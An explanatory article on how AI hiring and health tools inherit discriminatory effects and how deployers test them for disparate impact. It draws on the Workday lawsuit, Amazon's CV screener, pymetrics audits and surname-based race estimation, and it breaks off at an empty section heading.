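# Testing AI systems for discrimination and claiming that they are free of bias

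## What is a discriminatory effect, and how does an AI system inherit one?

Algorithmic discrimination is the unequal treatment of groups of people by software that scores, ranks or selects them. Employers use such software to sort job applicants, and hospitals use it to pick patients for extra care. Most of these systems learn from records of what people decided or wrote, and they can reproduce the inequalities in those records even when nobody intends it. Many organisations therefore test their systems for unequal effects. Some vendors also advertise their systems as free of bias, which is a much stronger claim than any test result can support.

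Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, brought one of the first American lawsuits over AI in hiring. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software, without getting any of them. He says he applied for one of these, a customer-service job at Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. These details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), in which the judge assumed Mobley's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, to decide whether the case could continue.

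Unum is the deployer here, the organisation that uses a system on real people. Workday is the vendor, the company that builds or sells the system. Race, age and disability are protected characteristics, traits on which the law forbids discrimination. Mobley's complaint accuses Workday of discriminating in both ways US law recognises. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. American employment practice also calls this adverse impact, and European law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination. Disparate-impact claims rest on statistics and require no proof of the employer's intent, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) pointed out in a note on the case, and this matters a good deal when software sorts applicants.

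Discriminatory intent is hard to assign when an employer screens applicants with a vendor's tool. At a hearing in the case against Workday, the judge described a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers know nothing about this. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. The court reasoned that nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be held liable as the employer's agent, and it let the case proceed on that theory.

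Nobody has yet established that a model rejected Mobley. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the Employee Relations Law Journal, cautioned that the parties still had to test in discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, whether his quick rejection shows that AI was involved. Workday says it is a software vendor and made none of the decisions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company asked the court in November 2026 to stop applicants from suing as a group, and Judge Rita Lin will hear the request in March 2027.

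### The three-step test for disparate impact

A disparity alone does not break the law. HR-Guide's *EEO* sets out the test that Congress wrote into Title VII, the main US statute on employment discrimination. The burden of proof moves back and forth:

1. The plaintiff proves, generally through statistics, that a particular practice has a substantial adverse impact on a protected group.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job-related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
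3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative: another practice that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity.

*Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, a University of Miami Law Review article on the Mobley case, describes the first step slightly differently, as showing a statistically significant impact. (A cruder rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, calls for scrutiny when a group's success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's.) Either way, a plaintiff has to name a specific practice, and Workday strongly disputes that the plaintiffs have done so. It says that two different companies built the three features in dispute, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and lack of response from 112 employers that had switched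 one on as from nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, the software may not explain the rejections, but applicants' declarations are a weak substitute for comparing rejection rates.

A selection process can be discriminatory at one stage even if its final result is balanced. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982, reproduced on FindLaw), an exam had barred a disproportionate number of Black employees from promotion. The employer then promoted Black candidates at a higher rate than white ones and offered this "bottom line" as a complete defence, which the Supreme Court rejected. By the same reasoning, an employer could be liable for using a biased screening model even if its recruiters choose fairly among the applicants who pass.

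In *Catherine Natsu Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority*, Judge Mansmann held that an employer can justify a discriminatory cutoff score on an entry-level exam only if the score measures the minimum qualifications for doing the job successfully. A screening score that only correlates with good performance would have trouble meeting that standard. Plaintiffs often struggle to prove that a suitable alternative exists. HRMorning describes a woman who lost her challenge to a fire department's test because she had not shown that people who barely passed her preferred test would be about as qualified as people who barely passed the department's. Private plaintiffs can still use all three steps, although Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop enforcing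 civil rights law on this theory.

### Past decisions as labels

A screening model that uses machine learning is trained on past cases. Each case has inputs, such as the words of a CV, and a label, which is the outcome the model should predict. Training adjusts the model until its predictions come close to the labels, so any bias in the labels also biases the predictions.

A team at Amazon had been writing programs since 2014 to review CVs and give each candidate one to five stars, five people familiar with the work told Reuters (Dastin, 2018, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*). The models learned from patterns in ten years of CVs, most of them from men (Recruiter, 2018, *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women*). By 2015 the company realised that its ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral.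 The model marked down CVs with the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, according to passages of the Reuters story quoted by the blog Super Punch (2018). It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

The number of men in the data cannot fully explain the penalty on the word "women's". Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply and the company hires one in ten of each. The word then carries no information about who gets hired, so marking it down would not improve the predictions. The tool would learn a penalty if recruiters had hired women at a lower rate, because the word would then be correlated with rejection. It would also learn one if the label it was trained to predict amounted to "resembles the people we already employ". Goodman gives this second explanation in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring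 Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union. She argues that a tool that looks for CVs like those in its training set is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce. In both cases, the label records whom Amazon used to hire rather than who would do the job well.

Amazon edited the programs to treat the offending terms as neutral. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* reports that the company had abandoned the tool by early 2017 because it could not rule out that the model would discriminate in other ways. Bias may not have been the only reason. The Reuters story, as reprinted in Arab News (2018), noted that the technology was returning results almost at random.

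### A label that measures the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to find patients with complex needs and offer them additional help. The algorithm gives each patient a risk score. At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, judging by signs of uncontrolled illness. The disparity came from the choice of label, and no one had to make a biased judgement about any single patient to produce it.

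The algorithm predicted health-care costs, which understate how ill Black patients are. Unequal access to care means that less money is spent on them than on White patients with the same level of need. Cost still looks like a reasonable label for illness, since sick people usually cost more and every insurer has the figures. In an invented example, two patients are equally ill, but last year the White patient received $10,000 of care and the Black patient received $7,000. An algorithm that predicts cost perfectly will rank the Black patient lower, so that patient has to become sicker to reach the score that brings extra help.

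*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that remedying the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who receive additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%. That is a large difference to result from the choice of which variable to predict. An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem because it compares the predictions with the same costs the system was built to predict.

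### Groups missing from the data

Training usually minimises the average error over all cases, so a group's errors count in proportion to its size. If a group makes up 2% of the records and the model gets 30% of that group wrong, those mistakes add only 0.6 of a percentage point to the overall error rate. A developer who looks only at the average will hardly notice them. Goodman suspects that something similar happened at Amazon. Presumably few of its existing engineers had attended the women's colleges that the tool marked down, so the model had little or no evidence that graduates of those colleges make good engineers.

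### Associations in human text

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, pick up bias without being trained on hiring or health labels. They learn to predict the next word in very large amounts of text. If the text mostly describes nurses as women and engineers as men, following that pattern makes the predictions more accurate, so training reinforces it. The model still has these associations when an employer uses it to compare CVs.

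Copying human text explains only part of a language model's bias. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) collects studies that typically find stronger biases in models' output than in the training text or the people who wrote it. It also reports that models prefer text written by language models, a bias that can hardly come from human writing. In hiring experiments it describes, people who worked with a moderately biased system mirrored its racial preferences almost exactly. Such decisions could then become part of the records used to train later models.

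Developers' choices also seem to matter. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) tested six leading models with descriptions of students that varied across 15 demographic groups, 9 levels of detail and 10 kinds of educational decision. Each model gave 30 responses per combination, for a total of 243,000. The models differed so much that the bias may reflect how their developers trained them. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of whether writing style alone can trigger biased marking, cites earlier work on student selection in which the size and even the direction of the bias changed between versions of a model. Web text alone would probably not produce that much variety, since the big models learn from much of the same web.

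### Data written by a biased model

Good human text is scarce, so developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text or records that a model generated. The new model can take on the biases of the model that generated its data, and may amplify them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this "bias inheritance" in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*.

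Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran this loop under controlled conditions in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, which they used for the next round of training, and they repeated the cycle for five rounds. In the "seeded" version, the model continued the first 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a real biography, so it wrote about half of the text. In the "few-shot" version, it saw three real biographies and wrote a new one. In each round, they trained either the same model further or a fresh copy.

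To measure bias, the researchers gave the model real biographies kept out of training and had it choose between the correct profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. For each of the 28 professions, they subtracted the model's accuracy on women's biographies from its accuracy on men's. They squared these differences, averaged the squares and took the square root of the average, so that gaps in opposite directions could not cancel out. The table gives the result in percentage points.

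| Training after the first pass on human text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.18 | 12.57 | 11.31 | 12.44 | 12.57 | – |
| Seeded, same model | 13.18 | 15.84 | 15.37 | 15.90 | 20.37 | 19.38 |
| Seeded, fresh copy | 13.18 | 17.51 | 17.40 | 14.15 | 18.34 | 17.92 |
| Few-shot, same model | 13.18 | 16.36 | 18.82 | 15.64 | 13.93 | 13.45 |
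| Few-shot, fresh copy | 13.18 | 16.39 | 16.44 | 18.15 | 19.66 | 18.90 |

The gap stayed between 11 and 13 points with human text, but reached 19 with seeded synthetic text and the same model throughout. For example, the model at first recognised male nurses about 9 points less often than female nurses, and after five rounds this difference had grown to about 43 points.

The few-shot run with the same model is a weak counterexample. Its gap rose and then fell, but by then the model was breaking down. Its accuracy on professions had dropped from 80% to 72%, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options, had fallen to 24.6%, about the same as guessing. A model that is less able to tell professions apart has less room for a gap between men and women.

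Proskurina and colleagues also conclude that fairness deteriorates before general ability does. This pattern is clearest in the first round, when the seeded runs had a wider gap and an almost unchanged MMLU score. In later rounds, fairness and MMLU declined together, and MMLU also fell in the human-text run. Results for individual professions were noisy. For fashion and other models, the gap swung from 21 points in women's favour to 24 in men's within a single round. Because the study tested one tiny language model and one characteristic, the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

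Larger models do not all drift the same way. Li and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on sets of 3,600 examples for the gender tasks, with the model itself having written between 0 and 50% of the text. The added text raised accuracy on men's biographies and lowered it on women's. It also raised the salaries the model recommended for both sexes, but more for men. In most of these runs the researchers deliberately prompted for biased text, which an ordinary developer would not do, so their run with neutral instructions is more informative. In that run, over several rounds with half the data synthetic, recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women. A shortage of women in the synthetic text was not the cause, because under the neutral instructions Llama had written more biographies of women than of men for most professions, including software engineering.

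GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, produced the opposite result. When Li and colleagues replaced half of a set of 89,600 biographies with synthetic ones, recommended pay fell for men and rose for women. They suspect that OpenAI's earlier fairness training had biased the model in favour of women and that the synthetic data amplified this bias. If so, the loop strengthens whatever bias already exists in the model that writes the synthetic data.

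The same thing can happen with tables of data. A developer who needs more records may show a language model a few real ones and ask for others like them. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) examines how a skew in those examples carries over into the generated records, which are then used to train an ordinary classifier.

### Why deleting the protected characteristic fails

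Removing race, sex or age from a model's inputs prevents it from treating two otherwise identical records differently. It does not remove the disparity, because other inputs act as proxies, variables that stand in for the missing one. For example, Mobley's CV lists Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, and the year 1995, which together suggest his race, sex and age.

A little algebra shows what happens. Suppose past recruiters gave men with a certain CV, *x*, a rating of *m*(*x*), and gave women with the same CV a rating *d* points lower. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a person with this CV is a woman. A model that cannot see sex does best by predicting the average rating for everyone with that CV:

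(1 − *p*(*x*)) · *m*(*x*) + *p*(*x*) · (*m*(*x*) − *d*) = *m*(*x*) − *d* · *p*(*x*)

The model still applies the old penalty, in proportion to how strongly the CV suggests that the candidate is a woman. If *d* is 10 points, a CV that mentions a women's chess club, with *p* at 0.95, loses 9.5 points, while a CV with few such hints, with *p* at 0.2, loses 2. A man who coached the women's chess club also loses 9.5 points. If the developer deletes the word "women's", the model estimates *p* from whatever remains, such as the college or the verbs, which is why Amazon's edits gave no guarantee. The penalty stops affecting the ranking only when the remaining inputs contain no information about sex, and removing that information may also remove much that is useful about the candidates.

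Li and colleagues tested a form of deletion by replacing sensitive words in synthetic text, such as "Arabic", with a blank marker. This helped noticeably when synthetic text made up 5% of the training data, but as the share grew, subtler cues had more influence and masking the words was no longer enough. Deletion helps even less when the label is wrong. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race as an input, yet it predicted lower costs for Black patients than for equally sick white patients.

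Deletion also prevents anyone from comparing outcomes between groups, because the comparison requires knowing who belongs to which group. Workday now argues that the data obtained in discovery contain no ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age.

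## How do deployers test their recorded decisions for unequal outcomes?

A deployer that knows which applicants belong to which group can compare the share of applicants who succeed in each group. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to decide which decisions to count together and to find out who belongs to which group. Free software libraries such as AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn calculate such measures, but *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) points out that users have to assemble the rest of the audit themselves.

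The standard American method comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. A proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

### Step 1: Define the decision

Hiring usually has several stages, such as a software screen, an interview and an offer, and each selects some applicants and rejects others. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines starts with the final result for each job and, in most cases, turns to the separate stages only if that result shows a disparity. An employer that tests only the final result takes a legal risk under *Connecticut v. Teal*, even if that result is balanced, so it should also test the software's output.

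The deployer also has to decide who counts as an applicant. The EEOC counts everyone who showed interest in the job except people who withdrew voluntarily. Withdrawals need a separate check, because selection rates will not show the effect of a requirement that drives one group away before the decision. Selection rates also do not show whether the rejections were correct. Measures that compare error rates can show this, but they require knowing how the rejected applicants would have performed.

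### Step 2: Collect group data

The guidelines call for records by sex and for five racial and ethnic groups (EEOC, 2024). Employers with many applicants may keep records for a suitable sample instead. If an employer has no records and employs few people from a group relative to the labour market, the agencies may infer that its selection process has an adverse impact. The guidelines do not cover age or disability, although the same arithmetic works for both.

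Deployers can collect demographic information to test a model without giving that information to the model. The vendor pymetrics, which screens applicants with online games, asks for their gender and race in an optional survey after they finish playing. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues inspected its code for *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* and confirmed that pymetrics used the answers to test its models, not to train them.

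Workforce statistics are a poor substitute for applicant records because they leave out everyone the employer rejected. These statistics may also become scarcer, because the Trump administration moved in July 2026 to end the yearly demographic reports that employers file on their staff, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026).

### Step 3: Calculate selection rates and impact ratios

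A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who receive the favourable outcome. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In an example from the EEOC, an employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants. The rates are 60% and 30%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.50, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

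The four-fifths rule can miss large differences in rejection rates when almost everyone passes. The EEOC gives the example of an arrest-record check that disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so their ratio is 0.94, well above the rule's threshold of 0.8. But the check rejects Hispanic applicants at two and a half times the rate of white applicants, and the agencies would still treat this as adverse impact.

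The ratio also depends on the cut-off score. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. If the employer accepts everyone above the higher-scoring group's average, it accepts 50% of that group and 42% of the other, and the ratio of 0.84 passes. If it accepts only people who score above 90% of the higher-scoring group, it accepts 10% and 6.9%, and the ratio falls to 0.69, even though the model and the applicants are the same. A vendor's test result therefore applies only to the cut-offs the vendor tested, and an employer that interviews only the few highest scorers needs a test at that cut-off.

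### Step 4: Test whether chance could explain the gap

If an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.75. But hiring one more Black applicant in place of a white one would reverse the gap, so the EEOC would not infer adverse impact from these numbers alone.

A significance test makes this judgement more systematic. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use the pooled two-proportion z-test. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the two selection rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of applicants. The test first calculates the selection rate for both groups together:

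*p* = (*s*₁*n*₁ + *s*₂*n*₂) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

It then divides the gap between the groups by the typical size of a chance gap, assuming that both groups really have the same probability of success:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

If *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, a gap this large would arise by chance less than about 5% of the time. *z* is 0.5 when 16 of 80 and 3 of 20 people are hired, and 3.1 when 48 of 80 and 12 of 40 are. Large samples make even small gaps significant. If the arrest-record check had covered 1,000 people in each group, *z* would be 5.3.

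Bommasani and colleagues count a gap as adverse impact only if the ratio of selection rates is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant. The EEOC normally relies on the ratio alone, because a significance test often misses large, real gaps when few people are selected. When many people are selected, it may also count a gap with a ratio above 0.8 if the gap is statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. Deployers should therefore report both the ratio and the test result.

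### Step 5: Repeat for each job and for combined groups

A deployer can get opposite answers from the same calculation depending on whether they analyze jobs separately or together. In this invented example, 500 people from each group apply for each of two jobs.

| | Group 1 selected | Group 2 selected | Impact ratio | Size of *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 400 of 500 (80%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.75 for group 2 | 6.9 |
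| Job B | 200 of 500 (40%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.67 for group 1 | 6.3 |
| Both jobs pooled | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1.00 | 0 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, but the gaps favor opposite groups and cancel out in the pooled figures. A larger sample would not reveal the gaps, because the pooled ratio would still be 1.00.

Pooling can also create a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose an employer selects 80% of applicants from both groups for job A and 20% from both for job B. If 400 people from group 1 apply for job A and 100 for job B, the employer selects 340 of them. If 100 people from group 2 apply for job A and 400 for job B, it selects 160. The ratio of the pooled selection rates is 0.47, although the two groups have equal rates within each job. The pooled ratio may still reflect differences in who applies for which job, but it does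 not show that the screening favours either group.

Testing by race and by sex separately can also miss disparities against combined groups, such as Black women. The EEOC does not require employers to test combined groups, on the grounds that a procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex is unlikely to have one against a subgroup. But suppose 100 Black women, 100 Black men, 100 white women and 100 white men apply, and the employer selects 40 Black women, 60 Black men, 60 white women and 40 white men. The selection rate is 50% for Black applicants, white applicants, women and men. Black women still have an impact ratio of 0.67 (their 40% rate divided by the highest rate, 60%), and the gap is statistically significant.

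### Step 6: Correct for the number of tests

An employer that tests its decisions for 100 jobs at the 5% level should expect about five statistically significant gaps even if its process treats everyone equally. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. It starts from each test's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

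Suppose five jobs have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30. The correction sorts them from smallest to largest and compares them with rising limits, here 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. It finds the last p-value within its limit, here the third, and flags that job and all those before it. The fourth job would have been significant if tested alone, but the correction does not flag it.

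The correction for multiple tests suits someone surveying many jobs, but a person rejected for one job has less reason to care how many others the employer tested. Bommasani and colleagues similarly argue that uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement, because the EEOC can choose to investigate only the employers whose positions show adverse impact.

### What millions of pymetrics applications show

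Bommasani and colleagues applied this procedure to recommendations that employers had received. For each role, pymetrics had at least 50 current employees play its games, which measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. It then trained a model to distinguish their play from that of random people in its database. Applicants played the same games, and the model recommended those who scored above 0.5.

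The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Each position received 2,404 applications on average, so an applicant without a recommendation had little chance of reaching a human reviewer.

The table covers only applicants who reported their race, and its results by position include only positions with at least 30 such applicants. "Affected positions" are those with a ratio below 0.8 and a gap that is still significant after the correction.

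| Group | Pooled recommendation rate | Positions tested | Affected positions | Share of the group's applications that went to them | Estimated lost recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% | 11,513 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% | 29,320 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% | 647 |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% | 1,519 |

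In the pooled figures, the lowest rate is 90% of the highest, so every group passes the four-fifths rule. But the pooled gap between Black and White applicants is far too large to be chance (*z* is roughly 40 with this many applications). Testing each position separately shows where the larger gaps are. These tests find adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 positions, or 136 without the correction.

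About 31% of Black applicants and 19% of Asian applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact against their group. The authors' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives 26% and 15%, but the paper reports these as shares of applications, not applicants.

The last column gives an estimate of how many more of a group's applications the models would have recommended if, in the affected positions, they had recommended that group at the same rate as the most selected group. Black applicants lost 11,513 recommendations out of 39,986 applications, an average gap of about 29 percentage points, which is too large to be a borderline failure of the four-fifths rule.

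Stanford HAI illustrates how pooling positions can hide unequal outcomes with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. At pymetrics, much of the masking probably occurred because many positions with small gaps diluted the fewer positions with large ones. Large gaps in the opposite direction were rare, since only four positions had an adverse impact on White applicants.

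Black women fared worse than the results for race alone suggest. The models had an adverse impact on them in 56 positions, or 8.48% of those tested, but 43.84% of Black women's applications went to these positions. For Black men, the figures were 71 positions and 35.43% of their applications. An employer that tested only by sex would have seen very little of this, because comparing all women with all men showed an adverse impact on women in only 17 positions and on men in one.

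About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four groups in the table, so Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to understate the problem. This is reasonable, because they could not count these people or test positions with too few reports. The percentages could be too high or too low, because the applicants who answered and the positions with enough answers may not be typical. The data end in 2022 and come from a single vendor that assesses applicants with games. A tool that reads CVs could behave differently.

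The researchers also did not measure whether the scores predict good work (job validity), and they could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. The results therefore address the first step of a disparate-impact case but not the employer's justification. Stanford HAI overstates the findings when it says the tools "increase racial bias", because the study does not show how human recruiters would have treated the same applicants.

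### Why two earlier checks looked better

Researchers at pymetrics examined 60 models that screened about 400,000 candidates for 26 employers. They reported an average impact ratio of 0.93 for Black candidates compared with White ones, and concluded that the models avoided disparate impact. But the models for some jobs could still have had a disparate impact. The ratios had a standard deviation of 0.10, so if they roughly followed a bell curve, about one job in ten would have been below the 0.8 threshold.

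The 2021 audit by Wilson and colleagues checked whether pymetrics tested its models before releasing them, as it said it did. The auditors received one blank template of the company's model-building code and seven completed versions from client projects, one of them with its full dataset. They found that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly. They also tried to get a biased model past the checks by manipulating the data on current employees, and failed. Before each model's release, a second data scientist at pymetrics had to review the model and a checklist of more than 100 questions.

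By agreement, the auditors did not question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combined groups. They also did not examine the company's yearly checks on models in use or whether the games measure anything relevant to a job. Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to Northeastern University, which received the money before the auditors delivered their findings. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but according to the paper, they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

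A model can pass the test that Wilson and colleagues examined and still fail in use. Pymetrics ran that test on typically more than 10,000 earlier players, with equal proportions from each group, and the people who apply for a particular job may be quite different. Wilson and colleagues raised this concern. They thought the company's later checks on real applicants were a reasonable safeguard, but did not audit them. Some of the affected positions that Bommasani and colleagues found may have used models that pymetrics later withdrew.

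The audit therefore does not contradict the 2026 findings, but it is easy to overinterpret. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents it as an example of accountable AI done well. That is fair as a description of the company opening its code to outsiders, which few vendors do, but an employer choosing a tool would still need results for applicants to its own jobs.

### Applicants whom every model rejects

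Testing each job separately does not show whether the same people are rejected everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues could follow individuals across employers. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or only about 20 people, received no recommendation. The pattern also appears in larger groups. Among those who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected by every model. If each model had independently rejected the average share of applicants, 41.8%, about 3% would have been rejected by all of them. In a more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate, the researchers found more people rejected everywhere than expected at every number of applications.

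Pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so someone who played badly, or just in an unusual way, applied to the next employer with the same results. In some cases, two employers used the same model, so the second application could not produce a different score.

As a comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Rejection by every employer was about as common as would be expected if the employers had decided independently. This comparison is limited as evidence that shared software causes total rejections, because the economists designed their CVs to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and even employers with no software in common would tend to reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure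 of applicants' quality.

The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. In a more realistic simulation, people applied only to jobs that shared applicants with the jobs they had chosen. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

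### When group data are missing

The simplest remedy is to ask people for their demographic information before they know the outcome, so that a rejection cannot affect who answers. Pymetrics told Wilson and colleagues that over 75% of players completed its survey. In the data that Bommasani and colleagues received, only 40.2% of applicants had reported their race, perhaps because employers could stop pymetrics from asking. In an internal study, pymetrics compared its survey with the records of four clients and found that people were more willing to answer pymetrics than the employer. This held across demographic groups, which is mildly reassuring but does not show that people who never answer have the same outcomes as those who do.

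If asking is impossible, an analyst can estimate race from surname and address. Lenders often face this problem, and Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, study how to assess disparities in lending without recorded race. The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) gives its formula:

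P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(surname | race) × P(race | area)

Both probabilities on the right come from the US census. Suppose an area is 20% Black and 80% White, and 0.5% of Black people and 0.1% of White people have a certain surname. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for Black people and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for White people. A person in the area with this surname therefore has a 0.10/0.18, or 56%, probability of being Black. If the area were 60% Black and 40% White, the probability would be 88%.

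The analyst can then count the first person as 0.56 of a Black applicant and 0.44 of a White one, and calculate selection rates from these fractions. This avoids forcing a guess about each individual, but it can badly understate discrimination. Suppose 100 applicants have a surname that makes them 80% likely to be Black, and 100 others from the same area have one that makes them 20% likely. The employer selects 40% of Black applicants and 60% of White applicants, whatever their surname, so the true impact ratio is 0.67. It selects 44 people with the first surname and 56 with the second. The weighted calculation gives:

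- **Black selection rate:** (0.8 × 44 + 0.2 × 56) / 100 = 46.4%
- **White selection rate:** (0.2 × 44 + 0.8 × 56) / 100 = 53.6%

The estimated ratio is 0.87, so a clear failure of the four-fifths rule looks like a pass. The error arises even though the census probabilities in this example are perfectly accurate. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) identifies the assumption responsible, which is that race has no connection with the outcome among people with the same surname, address and other recorded traits. An employer that discriminates by race itself violates this assumption.

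The same paper proposes an alternative, BIRDiE, which assumes instead that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race and area with the same other recorded traits. The example shows the basic idea. People with one surname are 60 percentage points more likely to be Black than people with the other, and their selection rate is 12 points lower. Raising the probability of being Black from 0 to 100% would therefore lower the selection rate by 12/0.6 = 20 points, which is the true gap.

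Real estimates have further errors because the inputs are imperfect. The census often undercounts minority groups, and its surname files leave out many of their less common names. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* warns that the resulting errors are strongly correlated with race, so they do not average out. BISG also assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race, an assumption that fails if, for example, families with the same surname and background settle near one another.

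*Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) discusses using BISG for LinkedIn members and cites reports that it works less well for younger people, which is a drawback when testing entry-level hiring. An extension of BISG adds first names to the calculation. If some applicants have reported their own race or ethnicity, a deployer can check the estimates against their answers, although these applicants may not be typical.

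BIRDiE's central assumption is that surnames do not affect outcomes among people of the same race. In hiring, this assumption fails if the surname itself influences a recruiter or model, for example by leading them to favour Black applicants whose names sound White.

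## How are language models tested for discrimination before they decide about real people?

A deployer that is still choosing a language model has no decisions about real applicants from which to calculate selection rates, but it can run a paired-input test. The tester gives the model the same application twice, changing only a signal of group membership, such as the name, and compares the answers. This tests for disparate treatment. It cannot detect a disparity that comes from differences between the applications themselves, so the deployer still needs to check selection rates once the system is in use.

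### The experiments with human employers

Economists developed the test to study employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs, giving some distinctively White names, such as Emily and Greg, and others distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha and Jamal. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that CVs with White names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points over the 6.5% callback rate for CVs with Black names. That is an impact ratio of roughly 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold.

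Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran the larger experiment that Bommasani and colleagues later reanalysed. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) report in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues give a gap of 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation.

The experiment is much easier to run with a language model in place of the employer, because nobody has to wait for a phone call and a researcher can submit the same candidate under hundreds of names.

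### A worked example

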